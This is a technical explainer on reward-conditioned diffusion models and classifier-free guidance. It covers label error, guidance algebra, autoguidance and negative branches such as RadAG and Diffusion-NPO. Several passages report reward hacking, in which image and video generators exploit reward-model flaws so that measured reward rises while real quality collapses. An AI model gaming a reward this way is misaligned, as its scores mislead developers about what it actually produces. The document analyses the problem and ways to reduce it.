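Luck is one form of label error. A single return is the action's average return plus chance, just as a reward model's rating is an output's true quality plus an error. Asking for a high label therefore selects for luck and overrating as well as for good actions and outputs.

Suppose quality and error are independent, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label is their sum. A label of 4 could then come from a quality of 4 with no error, for example, or a quality of 1 with an error of 3. Given a label of 4, the probability of a quality q is proportional to exp(−q²/2) · exp(−(4 − q)²/2), which is symmetric around its peak at q = 2. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly therefore produces outputs with an average quality of 2 when asked for a label of 4. If the model's developer rates those outputs with the same reward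 model, they average 4, so the ratings don't reveal the lower quality.

In this example, quality still rises with the target, but at half the rate. Rare but large errors do more harm. Suppose the labels are exact, except that the reward model wrongly gives 5 extra points for a pattern that appears in 1% of pictures, independently of their quality.

| Label requested | Average quality with bell-curve errors | Average quality with the rare 5-point error |
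|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

At each label up to 3, most pictures are really good. At 4, about 95% contain the pattern, because ordinary pictures with the extra points are more common than outstanding ones without them. The target therefore has a best value, and conditioning on anything higher is enough to produce reward hacking, in which quality collapses while the measured reward keeps rising.

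The aesthetic-only MIRO model gained appeal but lost GenEval points, which Dufour and colleagues describe as an example of reward hacking. Guidance may have made the GenEval loss worse.

In an image experiment, Yuan and colleagues used a fixed network as the true reward, so they knew it exactly. This network seemed to rate colourful natural scenes highly. They trained a second network to predict its ratings from noisy examples, then used the second network's gradient to steer the image generator Stable Diffusion. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened its gap from the true reward, and the pictures became more colourful and worse in quality. Because the generator was steered by a gradient rather than conditioned on reward, the result bears only indirectly on reward-conditioned models.

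Systems that maximise a reward directly can fail much more severely. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. The videos began to blur around step 15, developed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports unrealistic images full of artefacts across a wide range of rewards.

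### How much the data and better labels protect

Reward conditioning limits how much more common any output can become, which gives some protection that a reward maximiser lacks. Conditioning multiplies an output's frequency by p(y | z) / p(y), which is at most 1 / p(y). If 1% of the training examples carry the requested label, no output can become more than 100 times as common as it was in the data. A misleading pattern found in one picture in a million would appear in at most one sample in 10,000, and a pattern absent from the data would never appear.

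Beckham and colleagues make a related argument about designing molecules and other objects. Following the gradient of a learned reward tends to produce designs that are invalid or that the reward model scores too highly. They expect a generative model to reduce this problem because it also learns which designs are probable in the data. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) also describes reward hacking as common on inputs where the reward model is uncertain. An exact conditional model would seldom produce those inputs if they are unlike the training data.

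An experiment with a different method supports this reply. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adjusted an image generator's starting noise to raise an aesthetic rating. As that rating rose, two reward models not used in the adjustment rated the pictures steadily lower. A penalty that kept the starting noise statistically similar to ordinary Gaussian noise prevented this decline.

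But the protection weakens as the target becomes rarer. In the 5-point error example, only about 0.5% of pictures have a label of 5 or more, so the limit of 1 / p(y) is 200. At that limit, a pattern in 1% of the data could appear in every sample. The limit also applies only to an exact conditional model, and learned models are least accurate at rare labels.

Staying near real data doesn't guarantee quality either. *CoRe* repeated its experiment while also training the generator to reproduce real videos, which prevented the early collapse. Over 1,000 steps the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 68 to 64. The videos also became less varied.

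Better labels address the cause more directly. With bell-curve errors, the average quality at a label of 4 is 4 / (1 + v), where v is the variance of the error. Averaging four independent ratings of each output cuts v from 1 to 0.25 and raises the average quality from 2 to 3.2. Part of this gain arises because a label of 4 is rarer when the ratings are more accurate. If the user requests a label as rare as 4 was before averaging, the average quality rises from 2 to about 2.5.

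A user who knows the size of the error might try to compensate by asking for 8 to get a quality of 4. But with the original labels, only about one example in 130 million would have a label that high, so the request would be far outside the range of any realistic data set. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the raters share. If every rater gives the misleading pattern 5 extra points, the average rating is also 5 points too high, and the developer needs a rater that judges the pattern differently.

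## The classifier-free guidance rule, step by step

In the three-output example, a model asked for "high" still produces A, the worst output, 13% of the time, because raters sometimes labelled A "high". Guidance makes such outputs rarer at sampling time, without retraining the model. The earliest version used a separate classifier, and the classifier-free rule follows from it in a few lines of algebra.

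### Guidance by a separate classifier

Take the logarithm of Bayes' rule at noise level t and differentiate it with respect to the noisy example x. The term log p(y) doesn't depend on x, so it disappears, leaving

∇ log pₜ(x | y) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

The left side is the score of a conditional model. The right side is the score of an unconditional model plus the gradient of a classifier, which uses the noisy example to estimate the probability that the clean example has label y. Adding this gradient at every sampling step turns an unconditional model into a conditional one.

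Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained such a classifier on ImageNet pictures with the same noise as the generator's inputs. Their random sampler draws each new image from a Gaussian, whose mean they shift by the classifier's gradient multiplied by the variance. The derivation treats the classifier's log-probability as linear over one step, so the steps must be small. For the deterministic sampler, they corrected the noise estimate instead.

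With an unconditional generator, the plain gradient was too weak. The classifier assigned the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like members of that class. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore multiplied the gradient by a scale s. Because s · log p(y | x) = log p(y | x)ˢ, the scaling raises the classifier's probability to the power s, which favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of the requested class.

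They also applied the classifier to a generator that already took the class as an input. Such a generator already includes one power of p(y | x), so the total power, w, is s + 1.

| Generator | Classifier scale s | w | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 0 | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
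| Conditional | none | 1 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. By Bayes' rule, the unconditional generator with a guidance scale of 1 should produce the same distribution as the unguided conditional generator. Their FIDs were 33.03 and 10.94, so the learned classifier was a poor substitute for giving the generator the label. Adding classifier guidance to the conditional generator cut its FID from 10.94 to 4.59.

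### Two branches instead of a classifier

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) wanted to remove the classifier. It complicates training, and developers can't use a standard one because it must handle noisy images. Following a classifier's gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, which searches for changes to an image that fool a network. FID is computed from an image classifier's features, so classifier guidance might have improved FID only by producing images that fool classifiers.

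Their solution rearranges Bayes' rule:

∇ log pₜ(y | x) = ∇ log pₜ(x | y) − ∇ log pₜ(x)

A model trained with condition dropout provides both terms on the right-hand side, one with the condition and one without it. Their difference is the gradient of an implicit classifier, so there is no need to train a separate one.

The two routes agree on the data set with only the values −1 and +1. Suppose raters label +1 "high" and −1 "low". At t = 0.5 and x = 0.3, the exact classifier gives "high" a probability of 0.77, and the gradient of the log of that probability with respect to x is 0.93. The conditional score is 0.80 and the unconditional score is −0.13, so their difference is also 0.93.

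Adding w times this difference to the unconditional score gives the classifier-free guidance rule:

s_w(x, t) = s(x, t, ∅) + w · [s(x, t, y) − s(x, t, ∅)] = w · s(x, t, y) + (1 − w) · s(x, t, ∅)

Setting w to 0 ignores the label, and setting it to 1 gives plain conditional sampling. Above 1, the rule extrapolates past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. The same weights work for the denoiser, the noise estimate and the velocity because each is a linear function of the score at a given x and t, and the weights add up to one.

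In the same example, the conditional denoiser outputs 1 and the unconditional one outputs 0.54. At w = 2, the guided estimate is 2 · 1 − 0.54 = 1.46, which is larger than any value in the data. Guidance raises the velocity from 1.40 to 2.33, so the sample moves towards +1 faster. It still ends at +1, because both denoisers output 1 once little noise remains.

Ho and Salimans gave two reasons to doubt that the rule would work with learned networks. Classifiers derived from generative models are often worse than classifiers trained directly, and the difference between two network outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier. They argued that the second point also favours the method, since a sampler that doesn't follow a classifier's gradient can't be using that gradient to attack the classifier. In their ImageNet tests, the rule traded variety for quality much as classifier guidance does.

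For a reward-conditioned model, the implicit classifier estimates the probability of the target label. It learns this from the reward labels, so it also learns their errors, and a larger w gives those errors more influence.

### The sampling algorithm

With the deterministic sampler and steps of length h, the algorithm is:

1. Draw x from Gaussian noise and set t to 0.
2. Run the network with the target reward to get u₁ = u(x, t, y).
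3. Run the same network on the same x and t with the null symbol to get u₀ = u(x, t, ∅).
4. Combine the outputs: u_w = w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₀.
5. Update the sample, x ← x + h · u_w, and the time, t ← t + h.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until t reaches 1, then return x.

The algorithm generates only one image. Line 3 computes the unconditional branch's prediction from the current guided x, and the algorithm uses that prediction only to determine the next step.

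Ho and Salimans used a random sampler. It combines two noise estimates in the same way, converts the result into an estimate of the clean image, and draws the next, less noisy image from a Gaussian based on that estimate. After the last step, it returns the clean-image estimate. They found that hiding the condition in 10% or 20% of training examples worked about equally well, and better than hiding it in half.

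Guidance needs two network evaluations per step, so 50 steps take 100 evaluations. A program can run both evaluations as one batch, which saves time if the hardware has spare capacity. A classifier is usually smaller than a generator, so classifier guidance can be faster. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to make the comparison fair, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance at 2.97. They suggested feeding the condition into only the later layers of the network, so that the two evaluations could share the earlier computation.

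### Different notations for the strength

The same number can stand for different guidance strengths in different papers. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) weights the conditional branch by w and the unconditional branch by 1 − w. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) starts from the unconditional branch and adds a multiple of the difference. Ho and Salimans start from the conditional branch, so their scale of 0 means no guidance. In the table, g is Ho and Salimans's scale, which they write as w.

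| Form of the rule | Used by | Value of w |
|---|---|---|
| w · conditional + (1 − w) · unconditional | *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* | w |
| unconditional + s · (conditional − unconditional) | *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* | s |
| (1 + g) · conditional − g · unconditional | Ho and Salimans; Jiao and colleagues | g + 1 |
| unconditional + s · classifier gradient | Dhariwal and Nichol | s |
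| conditional + s · classifier gradient | Dhariwal and Nichol | s + 1 |

### The tilted distribution

With exact branches, the guided score is the gradient of the logarithm of pₜ(x) · pₜ(y | x)ʷ. For clean data, this corresponds to the tilted distribution

p_w(z | y) = p(z) · p(y | z)ʷ / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule aims at this distribution, although real samplers generally miss it.

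In the three-output example at w = 2, the products are 0.5 · 0.1² = 0.005 for A, 0.3 · 0.5² = 0.075 for B and 0.2 · 0.9² = 0.162 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.242, gives the shares in the third row below. The last column is the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the original data.

| w | A | B | C | Chance of "high" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0 |
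| 1 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.53 |

The chance of a "high" label can't exceed 0.9, because raters give even C that label only 90% of the time. Going from w = 4 to w = 8 adds only 0.04 to that chance and removes nearly all remaining variety. The signatures that merely accompany C also become more common, appearing in 47% of pictures at w = 1 and 67% at w = 2.

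Guidance also weakens the protection that conditioning gives against reward hacking. Conditioning alone can make an output at most 1 / p(y) times as common, but guidance can raise that limit to as much as 1 / p(y)ʷ. If 1% of examples carry the label and w = 2, the limit can rise from 100 to 10,000. A misleading pattern found in one picture in a million could then appear in about 1% of samples, instead of 0.01%.

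When a reward model always gives the same output the same label, p(y | z) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. The tilted distribution is therefore the ordinary conditional distribution at every positive w. Guidance can still change the samples in practice, because the label is uncertain while the example is noisy and because the networks and the sampler are inexact.

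Ho and Salimans report that the simpler approach of multiplying the whole conditional score by w, without an unconditional branch, produces blurry, low-quality images.

### The tilt as reward maximisation

The tilted distribution also maximises the KL-penalised reward objective for a particular choice of reward. For a pretrained distribution p, the objective is

E_q[r(z)] − α · KL(q ‖ p)

Its solution, p*, is proportional to p(z) · exp(r(z)/α). To see why, let Z be the normalising constant of p*. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

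α · log Z − α · KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when q equals p*.

Let the reward be r(z) = log p(y | z). Then exp(r(z)/α) is p(y | z) raised to the power 1/α, and p* is the tilted distribution with w = 1/α. Plain conditioning (w = 1) corresponds to a penalty of α = 1, and w = 2 corresponds to α = 0.5. In the three-output example with α = 0.5, the objective is −0.71 for the tilt at w = 2, compared with −0.80 at w = 1 and −0.77 at w = 4.

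Uehara and colleagues therefore treat conditioning on a target property as a form of reward maximisation. In an earlier tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) count classifier guidance as a reinforcement learning method and call it value-weighted sampling.

The logarithm affects which outputs guidance removes. Replacing A with B raises the chance of "high" by 0.4, and so does replacing B with C. But the first change adds 1.61 to the logarithmic reward and the second only 0.59, so guidance works mainly by removing outputs that are unlikely to get the label. Reward-weighted training with α = 0.25, where the reward is the chance itself, reaches the same average chance as the tilt at w = 2 (0.76), but it keeps more of A (7% against 2%) and less of B (22% against 31%).

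If the penalty is measured from the conditional model instead, w = 1 + 1/β, where β is the size of the penalty, because that model already includes one power of p(y | z). *Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) proves a version of this result for one-step image generators, which learn to imitate a diffusion model in a single network evaluation. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the conditional and unconditional densities, and both the reward and the penalty are summed over noise levels. Maximising the reward minus the penalty gives the same training updates as imitating a diffusion model guided at strength 1 + 1/β. The proof covers the training of the one-step generator, so it doesn't establish that ordinary guided sampling reaches the optimum.

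### Steering by the gradient of a reward model

If a developer already has a reward model, its gradient can steer a generator that has never seen a reward label. To sample from the distribution proportional to p(z) · exp(r(z)/α), the sampler must add this term to the score:

∇ log E[exp(r(z)/α) | xₜ = x]

The average is over all the clean examples that could have led to the noisy x. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie et al., 2026) describes two common ways of estimating it. One generates several clean images from x, rates them and backpropagates through the whole generation process, tracing how each rating depends on every earlier computation. This takes a lot of memory.

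The method that needs less computation evaluates the reward only at the denoiser's output D(x, t) and follows the gradient of r(D(x, t))/α. This is biased because it uses the reward of an average of many clean images, whereas the exact term averages the exponentiated rewards of those images. In the data set of −1 and +1, suppose the reward is (1 + z)/2 and α is 1. At t = 0.5 and x = 0.3, the approximate gradient is 35% larger than the exact term. For a noisy value with a 10% chance of having come from +1, it is about a third too small.

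With this approach, the developer can switch to a new reward model immediately, without rating a training set or retraining the generator. But the reward must have a gradient, and every step requires backpropagation through the reward model and the generator. A guided reward-conditioned model needs only two forward passes per step.

Following a reward model's gradient can also exploit the model's weaknesses. Ouyang and colleagues steered an image generator with PickScore, a model of human preference. Weak guidance made no visible difference, and stronger guidance added more and more artefacts to a picture of a cockatoo. They attribute this to rewards that change erratically with small changes to the image. They instead train a small network to estimate the average in the exact term, with an extra loss that keeps its gradients well behaved. For one-step generation, they report results comparable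 to fine-tuned models with at least 60% less computation.

The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise finds that steering by an external reward gives stronger alignment than methods without one, but needs more computation and risks reward hacking. These side effects vary widely between methods. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) reports that a gradient method called Universal Guidance raised an aesthetic rating by 26%, but also raised FID, measured against the original generator's images, by 74% and weakened the match with the prompt by 3%. The paper's own method, UniCoDe, combines gradients with a search over four candidate images. It raised the rating by 61%, with FID up by only 3% and no loss in prompt match, but another measure of distance from the original generator's images tripled, and generation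 took about 41 times as long as without guidance.

Classifier-free guidance doesn't use the reward model's gradient, so it can't produce artefacts by following that gradient. It can still reproduce and amplify any flaw in the training data that the reward model rated too highly.

### RadAG

*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) tries to combine the low-compute extrapolation of classifier-free guidance with the direct steering of a reward gradient. It keeps the guidance rule but replaces the unconditional branch with a version of the generator deliberately made to score worse under the reward model.

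The method works on attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch. At each sampling step, the program runs the generator normally and rates its estimate of the clean image. It then backpropagates the rating only as far as the attention values of one late layer block, and shifts those values in the direction that lowers the reward. Rerunning the last few blocks with the shifted values gives a low-reward prediction, u_adv. The guided velocity is

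u_w = w · u + (1 − w) · u_adv

with w = 2 in the main experiments.

Jeon and Kim prove that for very small shifts, the reward of the clean estimate rises by w − 1 times the amount the shift lowered it. The guided prediction reverses the harmful change. The proof doesn't cover large shifts, and Jeon and Kim chose the size of the shift by trial. The proof also concerns the reward estimated at a single step, which may differ from the reward of the finished image.

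The method was tested with PickScore on 5,000 captions. The table compares it with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which follows the gradient of the reward at the denoiser's output, and with the best-scoring competing method on each generator.

| Generator | Unguided by reward | DPS | Best rival | RadAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 22.89 | 23.03 | 24.95 (NoiseTilt) | 25.29 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 23.07 | 23.21 | 24.65 (NoiseTilt) | 25.48 |
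| SD3 Medium | 22.05 | 23.31 | 25.59 (FreeDoM) | 25.27 |
| SDXL | 22.43 | 24.69 | 25.19 (FreeDoM) | 24.56 |

On the two FLUX generators, which produce an image in four steps, RadAG took 30% to 65% less time than the other reward-based methods. On the smaller generator, an image took about 1.9 seconds, compared with 2.8 for DPS and 0.6 without guidance. Two scores that weren't used for guidance also improved, ImageReward from 1.07 to 1.20 and HPSv2 from 0.296 to 0.321. Like PickScore, both are learned models of human preference, so they may share some of its flaws.

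RadAG's results were weaker on the older generators. On SD3 Medium, FreeDoM had a higher PickScore than RadAG but took 17.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.5 for RadAG. On SDXL, RadAG scored lower than DPS. It took about as long as DPS because the gradient has to pass through half of the network anyway in SDXL's architecture. The match between image and prompt, measured by CLIP, also fell from 26.9 to 26.3.

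Jeon and Kim also tried shifting attention in the direction that raises the reward and extrapolating towards the resulting prediction. For very small shifts, this should be equivalent to extrapolating away from the worse prediction. The two versions performed about equally well on FLUX.2-klein-4B, but on SDXL extrapolating towards the better prediction gave a PickScore of 22.94, compared with 24.57 for extrapolating away from the worse one.

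In a video test, the reward measured how closely the last frame matched the first, so that the video would loop. RadAG matched the frames better than Frame Guidance, a method that backpropagates through the whole generator, and took 561 seconds per video instead of 1,911. But both methods reduced motion to a little over 40% of its original level, which is an easy way to make the first and last frames match.

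## Choosing what to steer away from

The guidance rule subtracts a second prediction from the conditional one, and nothing in the arithmetic requires that second prediction to be unconditional. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes guidance as a balance between a target distribution and a guiding distribution, with the unconditional model as only one choice of guiding distribution. Write p₊ for the distribution behind the conditional branch and p₋ for the one behind the negative branch. With exact branches, guidance aims at a distribution proportional to

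p₊(z) · (p₊(z) / p₋(z))^(w − 1)

The negative branch therefore determines which outputs become more common. In *REG*, Gao, Zha and colleagues (2025) write out this ratio for classifier-free guidance and for autoguidance, which steers away from a weaker version of the same model. The table lists the other common choices.

| Negative branch | Top of the ratio | Bottom of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | examples labelled "high" | all examples |
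| Low reward | examples labelled "high" | examples labelled "low" |
| Negative text prompt | pictures that fit the wanted prompt | pictures that fit the unwanted prompt |
| Weaker version of the model | the main model's outputs | the weaker model's outputs for the same condition |
| Model trained on reversed preferences | outputs of a model tuned towards what people like | outputs of a model tuned towards what they dislike |

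Low-reward branches come in several forms. MIRO uses a set of low reward labels, and a robot policy can use failed attempts.

### High against average, high against low

In the three-output example, replacing the unconditional branch with the low-reward one at w = 2 raises the share of C, the best output, from 0.67 to 0.91.

| Negative branch | w | A | B | C | Chance of "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
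| None | 1 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Unconditional | 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Low reward | 2 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Unconditional | 4.7 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The unconditional branch needs a strength of about 4.7 to produce as much C, and at that strength it leaves far less of A. With the unconditional branch, the ratio is proportional to an output's chance of a "high" label, which rises fivefold from A to B but only 1.8-fold from B to C. With a low-reward branch, the ratio is proportional to the odds of "high" (the chance of "high" divided by the chance of "low"), which rise ninefold at each step. Odds also have no upper limit, and going from a 90% to a 99% chance of "high" raises the probability by a tenth but multiplies the odds by 11. A low-reward branch therefore keeps favouring outputs that are more certain to get the label.

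The two pushes are closely related during sampling. With two labels, the unconditional denoiser is an average of the "high" and "low" denoisers, which gives

D(x, t, high) − D(x, t, ∅) = p(low | xₜ = x) · [D(x, t, high) − D(x, t, low)]

The push away from the average equals the push away from "low" multiplied by the chance that the current noisy sample would end up with a "low" label. In the three-output example, that chance is 0.62 at the start of sampling, so the low-reward branch pushes 1.6 times as hard as the average. Once the chance has fallen to 0.05, it pushes 20 times as hard. Because this ratio changes during sampling, no fixed factor converts one strength into the other, and a value of w tuned for one branch may be far too strong for another.

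Steering away from the "low" label can overshoot the data. In the data set of −1 ("low") and +1 ("high"), the "high" denoiser always outputs 1 and the "low" denoiser always outputs −1. At w = 2 the guided estimate is 2 · 1 − (−1) = 3 at every step, so the deterministic sampler ends at 3, which is not in the data. With the unconditional branch instead, it still ends at +1. Real images are less cleanly separated than these two points, so the overshoot should usually be smaller. But if a reward model always gives the same image the same rating, its labels don't overlap either, so the risk remains.

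### What cancels in the difference

A feature that is equally common in both branches has a ratio of 1, so guidance doesn't push for or against it. If dogs appear in the same share of "high" and "low" pictures, steering away from "low" doesn't change how common dogs are, as long as dogs are unrelated to other features that affect the rating. Guidance does push for features that accompany good pictures without improving them. Photographers' signatures, which appear only on C, are 2.4 times as common under "high" as on average but 14.7 times as common under "high" as under "low", so steering away from "low" favors them more strongly than steering away from the average does.

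The same reasoning applies to a text prompt. If the negative branch drops the prompt and also switches the reward label to "low", the difference between the branches contains the effects of both the prompt and the reward, and one guidance strength controls both. Keeping the prompt in both branches cancels most of its effect in the difference and leaves the effect of the reward.

Errors can cancel as well. Suppose the conditional branch has an error e₁ at some point and the negative branch has an error e₀. The guided prediction then has the error

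w · e₁ − (w − 1) · e₀

If the negative branch makes the same errors as the conditional branch but twice as large, e₀ = 2e₁, and the guided error at w = 2 is zero. If the two errors are unrelated but equal in size, the typical guided error at w = 2 is about 2.2 times the conditional branch's error.

### A weaker version of the same model

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* by deliberately damaging a good ImageNet model with an FID of 2.56. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals, raised the FID to 4.98 at a 5% rate and to 15.00 at 10%. Guiding the 5% version away from the 10% version brought the FID back to 2.55, at w = 2.25. The team then added noise to the network's inputs instead, increasing the noise level by 10% in the main model and 20% in the negative one. Guidance again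 undid the damage, at w = 2.00. When one model had dropout and the other had noisy inputs, the best setting was w = 1, which means no guidance, so the negative model has to have the same kind of faults as the main model.

Undamaged models also have systematic faults. According to Karras and colleagues, training penalises a model heavily for assigning too little probability to a real example, so a network of limited capacity spreads its distribution too widely and sometimes produces broken images. A smaller, less-trained network spreads its distribution even more widely in roughly the same places. The ratio of the first distribution to the second falls with distance from the real data, so guidance pulls samples back towards that data.

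"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" argues that ordinary classifier-free guidance improves quality partly because the unconditional branch has a harder task and learns it less well. One of the paper's models has an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without. But the unconditional branch also covers every class, so guidance pushes samples towards the most typical members of the chosen class. Autoguidance gives both branches the same condition, and they differ only in quality.

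The table gives FIDs on ImageNet, with the guidance strength tuned for each method.

| Main model | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 512 × 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| Largest, 512 × 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Small, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Small, without class labels, 512 × 512 pixels | 11.67 | not applicable | 3.86 |

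For the small model at the higher resolution, the negative branch was an even smaller network with one-sixteenth of the training, which added only 3.6% to the training compute. A full-sized network with less training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller network with full training gave 2.13, so most of the benefit came from the shorter training. There was no benefit from training the negative model on less data or from lowering the numerical precision of a main model that already ran at reduced precision.

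Karras and colleagues conclude that autoguidance improves quality without reducing variety. They base this on example pictures and FID, which penalises missing variety only indirectly, and they leave separate measurements of precision and recall to later work. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for more caution in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They represent the conditional branch as several clusters and the negative branch as a single broad one, and they count autoguidance as a case of this model. In their solution, guidance exaggerates each cluster's features but also concentrates samples around a single point.

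If both branches in autoguidance receive the target label "high" and both are exact, they are identical and guidance changes nothing, so autoguidance is not a way to request a higher reward. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) connects autoguidance to rewards by treating the strong and weak models as if they were one network with a "high quality" and a "low quality" label. The reward is then how closely an output resembles the stronger model's outputs, rather than how much raters like it.

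Developers can also create the weaker model without preference labels. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) trains it on images that the main model generated. *Self-NPO* (2025) fine-tunes it on images from generation runs that stop early.

### When the negative branch is badly trained

Although a worse negative branch can improve the samples, a poor unconditional branch can also harm them. Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, which studied models fine-tuned for a new kind of input. Fine-tuning usually omits the condition in only 5% to 20% of training steps, and the new data set is often narrow, so the model loses much of its original ability to generate without a condition.

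An adapted model can keep its conditional branch and take the unconditional prediction from another model, with no further training. Zero-1-to-3 generates new views of an object from a single picture. Replacing its unconditional branch with that of Stable Diffusion 2.1 reduced the perceptual difference between the generated and correct views from 0.182 to 0.158. For Versatile Diffusion, which generates variations of a picture, using the original base model's branch lowered FID from 8.38 to 6.68. Using the branch of PixArt-α, an unrelated model with a different architecture, lowered it further, to 6.29.

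These results are compatible with autoguidance because the kind of error matters more than its size. A weaker model trained on the same task makes larger versions of the main model's errors, so subtracting it removes those errors. An unconditional branch that no longer models ordinary images well makes different errors, and guidance adds them to the sample with the opposite sign. Ho and Salimans concluded from their ImageNet tests that the unconditional task needs only a small part of a network's capacity. That may be true of a model trained from scratch on plentiful data but not of one fine-tuned several times.

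Training only the conditional branch can also damage the negative one. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (2026) examines student models trained to imitate a teacher. When the negative branch kept an extra input such as a reference image, matching only the teacher's conditional predictions reduced error in the conditional branch but increased it in the negative branch. Also constraining the difference between the branches limited the damage.

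### Negatives that learn what people dislike

Many developers fine-tune an image generator on pairs of pictures, raising the probability of the one people preferred. They then often use the tuned model for both branches, so the negative branch also moves towards pictures people prefer, which cancels part of the improvement. In *Diffusion-NPO*, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a separate negative branch by swapping the preferred and rejected picture in every pair. For methods that use a reward model with outputs between 0 and 1, they replace the reward r with 1 − r.

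The obvious approach is to use the model trained on the swapped pairs directly, but the two branches then differ so much that the images often deteriorate. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the weights. If θ stands for the original model's weights, η for the change from ordinary preference training and δ for the change from swapped training, the negative branch uses

θ + α·η + β·δ

with α and β between 0 and 1. A larger α keeps the negative branch closer to the conditional one.

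In one test, the conditional branch was always Stable Diffusion 1.5 after preference training, and only the negative branch changed.

| Negative branch | PickScore | HPSv2 (× 100) | ImageReward | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same tuned model | 21.12 | 27.19 | 0.27 | 5.65 |
| The original model | 21.26 | 26.96 | 0.13 | 5.63 |
| Swapped-preference model | 21.58 | 27.60 | 0.31 | 5.76 |

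The swapped-preference branch scored highest on all four measures, and its pictures had the higher PickScore in 84% of comparisons with the tuned model. Using the original model as the negative lowered three of the four scores. Wang and colleagues call this version autoguidance, but it isn't a close test of Karras and colleagues' method, because the original model differs from the tuned one in what it tends to draw as well as in how well it draws. In another experiment, using a mixture of 60% tuned and 40% original weights as the negative improved the scores, which suggests that the original model was too different from the tuned one.

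Longer preference training didn't explain most of the gain. After ten times the usual training, the tuned model alone reached a PickScore of 21.05, compared with 21.47 for ordinary training plus a swapped-preference branch. On ImageReward, however, the tuned model alone scored higher, with 0.398 after seven times the usual training, compared with 0.309 for the combination.

The best distance also depends on the measure. With DreamShaper, a customised version of Stable Diffusion, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 raised the aesthetic rating from 6.17 to 6.50 but lowered ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.66, below the 0.71 that DreamShaper achieved without the new branch. Mismatched prompts in the negative training data made the results slightly worse and mild blurring made them slightly better, but extreme corruption made the outputs stray far from the intended result.

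A single network can also learn both sides of a preference. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled each picture in a pair "win", "lose" or "tie" on five criteria: the human choice, PickScore, HPSv2, an aesthetic rating and a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the prompt. The network trains on every pair in both directions, learning to favour the preferred picture when given that picture's labels and the other picture when the labels are reversed. The "win" and "lose" branches therefore share weights and training images.

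To check what the network had learned, the team used its probabilities to predict which picture in a pair had the higher rating. On aesthetics, the "win" branch was right 50.8% of the time and the "lose" branch 53.3%, barely better than guessing. The difference between them was right 66.2% of the time, because everything else that makes a picture probable, such as a common subject, affects both branches and largely cancels. Using the difference gave little or no benefit for the human choice (58.7%, against 58.5% for the "win" branch alone) or for CLIP (59.4% for both).

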